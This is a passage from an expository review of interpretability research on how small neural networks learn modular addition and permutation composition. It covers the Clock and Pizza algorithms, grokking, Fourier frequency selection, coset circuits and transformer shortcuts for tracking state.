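where f is the unit's frequency and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ determine where the two waves peak. McCracken and colleagues tested this by replacing units in trained networks with fitted waves, for many combinations of training settings and ten seeds for each. In networks without attention, the formula worked in every layer without loss of accuracy across a large part of the range. In transformers it worked for the first layer, but the later layers also needed waves in a + b.

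Nanda and colleagues found that most units combined products of waves in a and b, but they measured the units after ReLU, whereas McCracken and colleagues measured them before. Applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of those waves, including a cos(w(a + b)) term, so both descriptions can be true of the same unit.

The main weakness of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is that it rules out little. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit that computes a wave of this kind satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Saying that a network uses the abstract algorithm therefore adds little to saying that its units compute waves at a few frequencies. That description excludes a lookup table, for example, but does not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

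Modular addition does not require smooth waves such as cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves, which jump between two values, also reach perfect accuracy as the number of hidden units grows.

### The disc and the torus

The same research group made a more specific claim in a second paper. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied all the first-layer units of a given frequency together. They proved that, if the inputs to these units follow the formula above, the phases determine the shape of the representation:

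- If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in each unit, the group as a whole carries just two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc.
- If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, the group carries cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) separately. These four quantities form a torus, the surface of a ring-shaped doughnut.

Neither case produces the Clock's representation, in which pairs with the same sum all share one point on a circle.

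Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded Zhong's own Clock and Pizza models. In both models, the inputs to a group of units with the same frequency formed a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those inputs. The units in both were also most active when a and b were close together, although Zhong and colleagues had considered this kind of dependence on a − b characteristic of the Pizza. So even the standard example of a Clock had not added the angles by the time the information reached its hidden units.

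The torus appeared in networks that concatenate the two embeddings. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that independent phases are enough to solve the task. With suitable output weights, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of hidden units grows. Equal phases are therefore another feature the task does not require.

To check that the two downloaded models were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained new networks of four kinds: transformers with constant attention, transformers with standard attention, and networks without attention that either added or concatenated the embeddings. The main text gives a total of 703 networks, but the appendix twice gives 703 of each kind, which would make 2,812. The larger figure is more likely, since the paper also refers to thousands of trained networks, but either is large enough for the comparison.

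For each hidden unit, they recorded which pair of numbers activated it most. They compared the distributions of these pairs between kinds of network, using a standard measure of difference. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while each differed from the concatenating networks by at least 0.17.

On Zhong's measures, however, the two kinds of transformer were less similar. The difference in gradient symmetricity was 0.77, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves label "very strong". Neither of Zhong's measures classified every network correctly, but that does not justify concluding that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics. A few units in the networks with standard attention also computed waves in the sum of a and b, as the Clock would. And the new networks differed from Zhong's in the optimiser, the amount of training data and several other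 settings.

### One algorithm or several

This dispute is partly factual. If the Clock means that attention adds the angles and passes the result to the hidden units, then Zhong's Model B does not implement it, and the first-layer evidence suggests that few if any similar networks do. Nanda and colleagues claimed only that attention and the hidden units together compute the sum of the angles, and the disc is compatible with that weaker claim.

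The rest of the dispute is mostly about how much detail to include in the description:

| What the description includes | Constant and standard attention | Adding and concatenating the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Waves at a few frequencies, which together favour one answer | Same | Same |
| The shape formed by the inputs to the first hidden layer | Same (disc) | Different (disc and torus) |
| How far the correct answer's score depends on a − b | Usually different | Different |

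McCracken and colleagues use the description in the first row, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues add the second, and Zhong and colleagues use the third. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still call the disc and the torus one solution, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives a disc. But that addition discards information about which number came first, so counting them as two is also reasonable.

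The finer distinctions help predict behaviour. Someone who knows that a network uses the Pizza algorithm can predict that it will be least confident about numbers that lie nearly opposite each other, and can predict which questions it will get wrong after losing a circle. Neither prediction follows from the abstract description. But only the abstract description applies to all the networks, so an analyst who had predicted it in advance would have been right more often.

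The choice of optimiser seems to matter little at this abstract level. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with p = 31 using many different learning rules, including nine common optimisers. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same computation with waves, and none produced the Pizza. The layout did change, with one modification to training spreading the computation from the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer to about 254. But these networks all concatenated their inputs, so the absence of the Pizza is expected given the results on the torus. The experiment does not show that the optimiser would matter as little in a network that adds its inputs.

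### Whether the reply covers the non-circular networks

McCracken and colleagues say they have answered all of Zhong's open questions about non-circular embeddings. They attribute the non-circular shapes to how researchers plot the embeddings. Researchers usually use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most, then plot one direction against another. If one direction has frequency 35 and the other has frequency 8, the plot shows a tangled curve even though the numbers form a circle at each frequency. In McCracken and colleagues' own network, with p = 91, pairs of directions formed circles only when both had the same frequency.

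This could explain some of Zhong's pictures, but not the percentages. Zhong's criterion measures how closely each of the first four directions separately matches a single cosine wave, and requires an average of at least 99.5%. Directions with frequencies 35 and 8 would both pass. If a network fails, at least one of its directions must contain something other than a single wave.

Some of the failing networks may still use familiar algorithms. The criterion is strict, because a whole network fails if more than 2% of the variation in just one direction comes from other frequencies. Principal component analysis can also blend two circles of nearly equal size, giving directions that contain both frequencies even though the circles themselves are intact. McCracken and colleagues found that about a quarter of their own runs contained some units that combined several frequencies. Removing such units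 had little effect on accuracy in the network where they tested this.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that networks usually form familiar shapes. They trained 100 networks of each kind with one, two and three layers and classified the shapes in each layer by counting their holes. The transformers mostly had discs in the first layer, and discs or circles after that. If around 90% of deeper transformers used something entirely different, it should have shown up here, unless it depends on Zhong's training settings. However, neither reply analyses the networks that failed Zhong's criterion. There is direct evidence of a disc in one disputed network, Zhong's Model B, but so far only a plausible explanation for the non-circular majority.

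## Modular addition: deriving the solution before training

Researchers found the circles of the Clock and the Pizza by examining the internals of trained networks. Modular addition is simple enough that a mathematician might have hoped to derive the circles from its definition. Several teams have since published derivations, all after Nanda and colleagues had described the circles. Grokking shows why each derivation also needs assumptions about the network or its training.

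### Memorising and generalising on the same data

A network that groks first memorises the training data and later switches to a solution that generalises. The task, data and architecture stay the same throughout, and both solutions answer every training question correctly. An analyst who knew only these things could not predict which solution the network would end up with.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training methods add to the usual penalty on errors:

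total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²

The constant α sets the penalty's strength. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, but this normally takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers from small weights, and weight decay favours such circuits. On this account, grokking occurs when a generalising circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but slower to learn. In a simple simulation of two competing circuits, performance on unseen questions never improved if the generalising circuit was less efficient. If the network learned both circuits equally fast, it generalised without a delay.

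A memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, while a generalising circuit already covers new examples, so the two should be equally efficient at some critical amount of data. Varma and colleagues used this to predict a previously unreported effect, which they named ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than this critical amount, it should go back to memorising, even if it has seen all of those examples before. They also predicted that the change would be sharp and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy.

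They tested this on one-layer transformers with p = 113. They trained each network on all 12,769 questions, then continued training it on a subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and the results were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory also allowed, but did not require, a mixture of the two circuits near the critical size. Of 200 runs with subsets slightly above that size, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen questions.

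These are advance predictions, but only about which kind of solution a network will end up with. Varma and colleagues relied on Nanda's work for the steps of the generalising solution. Efficiency also varied a lot between seeds, possibly because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others, so the critical amount of data differs from run to run. Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that training itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly.

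### Writing down the weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained networks that grokked without weight decay. He also wrote down a complete set of weights that solves the task. His network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its input. As in the units that McCracken and colleagues later described, a unit with frequency k receives

cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

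and contributes to the score of each answer c with weight cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), where φ₃ is a third phase.

Squaring a sum of two waves produces several new waves, including one in a + b and one in a − b. Multiplying these by the output weight gives a long list of terms, nearly all of which depend on the unit's phases. But if φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the phases cancel out of one term:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This term peaks at the correct answer in every unit, so its contributions add up across units. If the phases are otherwise random, the remaining terms differ from unit to unit and mostly cancel, and they cancel more completely in wider networks.

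Trained networks came close to this solution. The values of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, and training adjusted the other phases so that the unwanted terms cancelled better than they would by chance. The same construction works for any function of a plus any function of b, such as a² + b². *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of more than two terms and reports similar waves in networks trained to add four numbers.

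Gromov already knew that a transformer's solution could be reverse-engineered, since he cites a blog post about it. His formula also proves that waves can solve the task, but not that training will find them. He reports that both transformers and simpler networks failed on a³ + ab² + b, even when they trained on more than 90% of the questions, and concludes that it is unclear how to predict which functions a given architecture will generalise on.

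### The solution with the largest margin

Why would training prefer waves to other weights that fit the data equally well? Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, give an answer based on the margin. For a single question, this is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The margin of a network is its value on the worst question:

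margin = min over all (a, b) of [score of a + b − highest wrong score]

Larger weights increase all the scores, so the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same overall size. Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that as the penalty on weights becomes very small, the weights that minimise the total loss approach the largest possible margin.

Morwani and colleagues considered networks with squaring units, one hidden layer and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, with p an odd prime and all the questions in the training set. They proved that in every network with the largest margin:

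- each active unit has a single frequency, and its phases satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃;
- each of the (p − 1)/2 available frequencies appears in at least one unit.

The proof shows why a unit should specialise. On average, a unit's contribution to the margin is proportional to

Σ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j),

where the sum runs over the frequencies j, and û, v̂ and ŵ give the strength and phase of each frequency in the unit's weights for a, for b and for the answer. Since each term is a product of three strengths, dividing the weights between frequencies is wasteful. If a unit splits them evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to 71% of its former value and each product to 35%. The two products together then contribute only 71% as much as one frequency would.

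The theorem uses an unusual measure of weight size, chosen to suit units that square their input. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks under those conditions, almost all of each unit's input weight went to one frequency. With ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, the leading frequency's share was around 90%. The waves therefore appear even when the proof's exact assumptions do not hold.

Morwani and colleagues were explaining what Nanda's team had already found, so this was not a prediction in the ordinary sense. One part of the theorem, that the network uses every available frequency, also doesn't match Nanda's transformer, which used five of the 56 frequencies available for p = 113.

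### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learned every frequency if they received each number directly as a symbol. Adding either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers reduced the number of frequencies to a handful. The researchers do not know why, but they proved that a handful is enough.

Their theorem assumes that the network has already learned waves. Let n be the modulus (called p above), and suppose that the network uses m frequencies drawn at random. The score of each answer c is the sum of cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n) over those frequencies f, so the correct answer scores exactly m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δm, provided that

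m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five of the 29 available frequencies are enough. The correct answer then scores 5, and in at least 90% of random draws every wrong answer scores below 4.5. McCracken and colleagues report that the transformers Nanda's team trained had between three and eight frequencies.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the chosen margin. Raising δ to 0.5 increases the theorem's number of frequencies from five to 14. That number is also sufficient rather than necessary, and a network may use more or fewer. Even one frequency can solve the task, though with a poor margin.

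The growth rate is a better test. With ρ and δ unchanged, a modulus a hundred times larger needs only nine frequencies, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of widely different sizes, and a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very closely. So someone who assumed waves and a reasonable margin could have predicted roughly how the number grows, but not the exact number in a given network.

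### Which frequencies a network picks

When p is prime, the task favours no frequency over another. Doubling every number (modulo p) turns each correct sum into another correct sum. With p = 59, for example, 10 + 3 = 13 becomes 20 + 6 = 26. Doubling also turns a circle of frequency 1 into a circle of frequency 2, and other multipliers produce the remaining frequencies. So if the numbers are arbitrary symbols and the starting weights are random, every frequency is equally likely.

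The task and the architecture thus point to a family of solutions, and the seed selects one member. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how this selection happens. A unit's random starting weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies, which then compete. For one frequency in one unit, let α be its strength in the input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the mismatch φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃. Early in training, approximately,

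rate of change of α = 2p · αβ · cos D
rate of change of β = p · α² · cos D

while D moves towards zero. A frequency that starts out strong and well matched grows faster, and the stronger it becomes, the faster it grows. A small initial advantage is therefore enough to win. If all the frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest mismatch wins. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

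In principle, one can predict each unit's frequency before training from its starting weights, but not from the task. The analysis assumes small starting weights, squaring units and a training set that contains every question. Under these conditions the units hardly affect one another at first, so each unit in a wide network settles on a frequency largely independently. In a network with p = 23 and 512 ReLU units, each of the 11 frequencies came to dominate at least one unit.

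The assumption that units square their input is less restrictive than it seems. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring in a trained network, accuracy stayed at 100%, whereas replacing it with cubing reduced accuracy to about 4%. Their analysis also predicts that, even with perfectly balanced frequencies and phases, the scores have false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the correct answer. For 10 + 3 with p = 23, the correct answer is 13 and the false peaks are at 20 and 6.

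The architecture also determines whether the phases for the two inputs can differ. Morwani's network has separate weights for each input, so the phases can differ as long as φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. He's network applies the same weights to both inputs, so φ₁ and φ₂ must be equal, and equal phases produce the disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described. An analyst who knew that a network simply adds its two embeddings could therefore have predicted the disc without training it.

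Training does not always make one frequency dominant. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies a network with a single ReLU unit. If the unit initially responds only to 0 + 0 and its output weights favour the wrong answers, training weakens the response until the unit is inactive for every question. Its weights then stop changing and contain every frequency equally. For every prime p ≥ 5, random starting weights have a nonzero probability of leading to this outcome. In another construction, from an appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, the unit stays active but memorises one sum.

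A single unit cannot solve the task, and Morwani's theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) units, so Memana's result does not contradict the theorem. But Memana's result does disprove the stronger claim that training always drives an active unit towards one frequency.

The choice of frequencies is less random when the encoding of the numbers favours some of them. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network with squaring units that acquires frequencies one step at a time. In the paper's example, p is 20 and each number is encoded as a shifted copy of a pattern made from three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Anyone who knew this encoding would have a short list of candidate frequencies before training.

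### Deriving the waves from the training data

Morwani's and He's analyses both start by describing the weights as combinations of waves, a natural choice for someone who has already seen the circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead derives the waves from statistics of the training data. For each value of a, it takes the table of probabilities for every combination of b and the answer. When a is 3, the table pairs b = 0 with the answer 3, b = 1 with 4 and so on, which is a shift by three places.

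If the starting weights are small, these tables determine the main terms in the equations for early training. The next step is to find the eigenvectors, which are patterns that every shift only multiplies by a number. For shifts round a circle, these are the Fourier waves, because shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. Rewriting the equations in terms of these waves separates them into one group for each frequency, and the competition that He and colleagues described follows from this. Weight decay sets a threshold, so units whose frequencies grow too slowly shrink towards zero.

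To test the simplified equations, the team ran them alongside real training from the same starting weights, with p = 7 and 50 units. About half of the units developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted that frequency correctly for 93% of them. With only three possible frequencies, random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The test was small, and the team does not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

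The same method can be applied to a new task before anyone examines a trained network. The team chose XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, applied digit by digit in binary, so that 5 (101) and 3 (011) give 6 (110). For this task, the shared eigenvectors are the Hadamard basis, a set of patterns of +1s and −1s, which the team predicted would replace the waves. In the trained network, many units each came to concentrate on a single Hadamard pattern, and their weights grew.

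Deriving the solution before training is the right order for testing a task analysis, although the result was not very surprising. In 2023, Morwani and colleagues proved a more general theorem that also covers XOR and implies the same patterns under different assumptions.

### Deriving shapes from a task's symmetries

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, tried to predict the shape of the embeddings from rules that relate a task's questions to one another. They call these rules symmetries and studied three kinds of task:

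| Task | Symmetry | Shape derived |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, such as a + b | The order and grouping of the numbers do not matter | A closed loop, possibly winding through many dimensions |
| Finding the distance between two points on a graph (points joined by links) | Distances along a shortest path add up | The graph itself, for a simple path or cycle |
| Comparing people by age, height or weight | If A is below B and B is below C, then A is below C | An ordered line, for one attribute |

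Trained networks' embeddings had shapes like these. They also formed recognisable layouts for more complicated graphs, such as lattices, and for people who differed in two or three attributes, but the proofs do not cover those cases.

Even in the simple cases, the proofs assume much of what they are meant to explain. The proof for modular addition starts by placing the numbers on an interval whose two ends are joined, which is already a loop. The proof for graphs places neighbouring points one unit apart on a line or circle, and the proof for comparisons places the people on a line in the correct order. Hwang and Park also present the shapes before the theory. They show that the shapes suit the symmetries, but not that the symmetries force a network to form them.

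To study when a network generalises, they measured how far its predictions violated the symmetries in 20 runs per task. Runs whose violations fell below a certain level reliably reached perfect accuracy on unseen questions, while the others did not, though the cutoff was not exact. Some of this relationship is guaranteed, because a network that answers every question correctly and confidently cannot violate the symmetries by much.

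In a stronger test, Hwang and Park penalised networks during training for violating the symmetries. The penalty made networks generalise sooner on all three kinds of task, and up to about a hundred times sooner on modular addition without weight decay. However, it may also supply answers directly. If a network has learned 10 + 3 and is penalised for giving a different answer to 3 + 10, it has effectively been trained on both. The symmetries also cannot identify the algorithm, because any method that adds correctly satisfies them, including the Clock and the Pizza.

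## Permutations: combining them in pairs and in sequences

Modular addition is a simple case of group composition. A group is a set of operations in which any two, performed one after the other, have the same effect as a single operation from the set. One operation must do nothing, and every operation must have one that undoes it. Moving forward by 3 on a clock face is an example. Rearranging a row of objects is another, though the order in which rearrangements are performed can matter. Mathematicians have already worked out the theory of groups, so an analyst starts with a detailed account of the task's structure.

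### The six permutations of three objects

A permutation is a rearrangement, and three objects in the order ABC have six. One leaves them as they are, two rotate the row (giving BCA or CAB), and three swap a pair (giving BAC, CBA or ACB). Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB.

Every permutation can be built from swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Doing nothing takes no swaps and each of the two rotations takes two, so these three permutations are even, while the three single swaps are odd. Parities combine as they do when adding numbers, so two odd permutations in a row make an even one.

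A subgroup is a group inside a larger one. The two permutations that leave A in first place form a subgroup. Following each of them with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the pair that moves A to second place (BAC and CAB) or to third (BCA and CBA). The cosets of a subgroup, including the subgroup itself, divide the group into sets of equal size. In this example, each coset corresponds to one position of A. The even permutations also form a subgroup, and the odd permutations are its other coset.

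Mathematicians use the word "representation" in a narrower sense than neural-network researchers do. For them, it assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a of a group, in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. The six permutations have three of these:

- The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every permutation.
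- The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.
- The two-dimensional representation treats A, B and C as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation then rotates or reflects the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe.

In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation whose matrices rotate a circle.

### An algorithm for every group

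Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this mathematics to extend the modular-addition algorithm to every finite group. Their version, group composition via representations, has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

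When c is correct, c⁻¹ undoes ab, and the score is at its maximum. With the triangle's matrices, the correct answer scores 2, the three answers of the wrong parity score 0, and the other two score −1. In modular addition, the same formula gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues looked for this algorithm in networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. The 120 permutations have six irreducible representations besides the trivial one: the sign, two with 4 × 4 matrices, two with 5 × 5 matrices and one with 6 × 6 matrices. The network they studied most closely used only the sign and one of the two with 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation, which is the five-object counterpart of the triangle.

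The scores the algorithm predicts from these two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Using only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the hidden units' activity that matched the standard representation of ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

The evidence was weaker for the multiplication in step 2. Among the hidden units devoted to the standard representation, only 11.3% of the variation in activity matched the matrices for ab. Most of the rest matched the matrices for a or b separately, and 12.1% matched none of the three. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that this last part was a side effect of multiplying with ReLU units. Removing it did no harm. But their detailed explanation of how the units might multiply covered only the one-dimensional case.

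Chughtai and colleagues also trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and another 50 networks on the permutations of five objects. In every case, a few irreducible representations explained nearly all of the variation in the embeddings. Which representations a network learned, and how many, depended on the seed. Among the 50 networks, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation were the most common. The other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. They call this weak universality, because the networks learn solutions from the same family but not necessarily the same solution.

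Their attempt to predict which member of the family a network would learn failed. They had expected networks to favour small matrices, and so to learn none larger than 4 × 4 and to settle arbitrarily on one of the two representations of that size. But networks often learned five-dimensional representations, and they learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one. That other representation performs better for weights of the same overall size, so the kind of efficiency that Varma and colleagues used to explain grokking would have predicted the wrong one.

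### Coset circuits

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up for permutations of five and six objects and found what looked like a different algorithm. They examined the input to each hidden unit before ReLU. For almost every unit, the contribution from each permutation took only a few distinct values, and these values corresponded to the cosets of a subgroup.

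One of their examples is a unit that helps to establish whether the object starting in place 5 finishes in place 1. The unit adds two numbers. One depends on where the first permutation sends the object, and the other depends on the place from which the second permutation fills place 1:

| Intermediate place | Number if the first permutation sends the object there | Number if the second permutation fills place 1 from there |
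|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the first permutation sends the object to place 2 and the second fills place 1 from place 2, the numbers are −2 and 2, which cancel. If the second permutation fills place 1 from place 4, the sum is −4. The sum is zero only when the object finishes in place 1. ReLU turns negative sums into zero too, so the network needs a partner unit with all the signs reversed. The two units' outputs then add up to zero if the object finishes in place 1 and to a positive number otherwise. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

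Every network that Stander and colleagues trained also had at least two units that tested parity in a similar way. Other units relied on less obvious subgroups, including one with 20 elements.

No single step in this procedure looks like multiplying matrices, yet the procedure would pass many of the earlier tests. The numbers in each column of the table depend only on the movement of one object and add up to zero. Any set of numbers with these two properties is a weighted sum of entries from the standard representation's matrices, so a test for the standard representation would find it in these units whether or not the network was following the three-step algorithm. After a lot of work to understand why the two teams disagreed, Stander and colleagues concluded that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

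### One irreducible representation per unit

Wu and colleagues later unified the two accounts, as Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues explain in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026). A unit that uses an irreducible representation could in principle give each permutation g any weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g). On the unified account, the weights have a simpler form, which mathematicians call rank one:

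value for g = u · ρ(g)v

Here u and v are two fixed directions. The matrix moves v, and the unit measures how far the result points along u.

In the triangle example, if v points at corner A, the six matrices can move it only to the three corners. Two permutations lead to each corner, and each such pair is a coset. The unit's value depends only on where A ends up. The unit therefore contains an irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found.

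Whether the network multiplies matrices then depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Multiplying two matrices means adding up many products of single entries. Marchetti and colleagues construct a network in which small groups of rank-one units each supply one such product, so the layer as a whole multiplies the matrices, although no single unit does. The original prediction was right about the components and arguably about the overall computation, but it did not include how the computation would be split among individual units.

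*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training leads to rank-one weights. The network has one hidden layer of squaring units, trains on every possible pair and starts with scores close to zero. During the first stage of training, the weights can change direction but not length. The proof uses a close approximation to the loss to show that, with probability one, each unit ends up with a single irreducible representation, or a linked pair if the matrices involve complex numbers. Each unit's weights for a, b and the answer also become aligned, much as the phases do in modular addition.

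The theorem does not determine which irreducible representation a unit will learn. That depends on the random starting weights, which favour larger matrices because they have more entries. For three objects, the two-dimensional representation makes up four-sixths of the starting weights on average, and the sign representation only one-sixth. In an experiment with permutations of four objects, more units learned the representations with larger matrices. Someone reasoning from the best attainable solution would have predicted the opposite, since small matrices can reach a higher value of the quantity that this stage of training increases.

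The proof also leaves some of the coset account unexplained. Rank-one weights don't have to be constant on cosets, because the triangle's six matrices move most directions to six different positions. He and colleagues prove that the units jointly give the right answers, but only for certain groups in which order does not matter. For other groups they rely on experiments, including one with a group of 21 elements.

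### Sequences and the limits of depth

An algorithm for combining a sequence of permutations must also specify which ones to combine first. The obvious algorithm tracks the current arrangement and updates it after each permutation. A recurrent network can work this way because it carries its state from one step to the next. But a transformer processes all positions at once and passes information between them only once per layer. To follow 100 permutations step by step, it would need about 100 layers, and many transformers have only a dozen.

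Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out what shallower transformers could do instead. An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that moves to a new state after each input. It can track, for example, how objects are arranged or whether a switch is on or off. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the sequence length.

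They proved that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length. For permutations, one layer combines neighbours in pairs, the next combines the pairs into groups of four, and so on. This works because the grouping does not affect the result:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Seven rounds are enough for 100 permutations, since 2⁷ is 128. Most of the intermediate results are instructions for getting from one point in the sequence to another, not arrangements that the objects ever pass through.

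Some automata have even shallower solutions, whose depth does not grow with the length of the sequence. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe one for permutations of three objects. Every such permutation is a rotation, possibly combined with one fixed swap, and a swap reverses the effect of any rotation that comes after it. The final arrangement therefore depends only on the parity of the number of swaps and the sum of the rotations modulo 3, where each rotation counts as positive or negative depending on whether the number of swaps before it is even or odd. Attention can add up contributions from the whole sequence at once, so a fixed number of layers is enough.

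For five objects, no such decomposition exists. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot track five objects over arbitrarily long sequences, unless two classes of computation that researchers generally believe to be different are the same. The task descriptions for three and five objects are almost identical, and the step-by-step algorithm solves both tasks. The analyst can distinguish the tasks, and see that the step-by-step algorithm is implausible, only by also considering the transformer's limited depth.

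Training does find shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences, although training was unstable and the more complex groups needed more layers. The team found some components that matched the constructions in the proofs in a network that tracked a position between two walls, but did not establish that the networks had learned those constructions.

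The constructions also suggested how the networks would fail. A transformer can compute parity by adding up the 1s in a sequence and then converting the total to "odd" or "even". If it learns that conversion only for the totals it has seen, it should go wrong on unusual ones. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences with about equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from a half, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. Recurrent networks made no errors in either test, and neither did transformers trained to write down each intermediate state and attend mostly to recent ones. Knowing the architecture thus helped predict errors that there was no reason to expect from the task alone.

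### Two mechanisms in trained transformers

Li and colleagues opened transformers that had learned to track three or five objects through 100 permutations. Before reporting what they found, they set out four candidate algorithms and worked out what each would look like from the inside:

| Algorithm | Method | Layers needed | Found in trained models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Update the arrangement one permutation at a time | Grows in step with the length | No |
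| Parallel | Compute a few totals over the whole sequence | Fixed (known for three objects, unlikely for five) | No |
| Associative | Combine neighbouring stretches, doubling their length each time | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Yes |
| Parity-associative | Compute the parity first, then find the rest by combining stretches | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Yes |

In one test, a form of interchange intervention, Li and colleagues used two sequences that differed only in their first permutation. They copied a model's activity at the first few positions of one layer from its run on the first sequence into its run on the second, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In the associative algorithm, information about the first permutation travels about twice as far with each layer, so changing the answer should require replacing exponentially more positions in deeper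 layers. Some models showed this pattern. In others, there was an intermediate region where the replacement corrected part of the answer but left its parity wrong, as expected under the parity-associative algorithm.

Attention heads select which positions a model draws information from, and parity-associative models also had heads that concentrated on odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd permutations at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with about 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model. Li and colleagues caution that a model using a given algorithm must show these signs, but a model that shows them may be using a more complicated mechanism.

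One of the two mechanisms, the associative algorithm, closely resembles the general shortcut that Liu and colleagues had described in theoretical work three years earlier. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the other, the parity-associative algorithm. In hindsight that algorithm makes sense, because a single transformer layer can compute parity, and knowing the parity eliminates half of the possible arrangements. Predicting the shallowest known solution, the parallel algorithm, would have been wrong for three objects, since no model used it.

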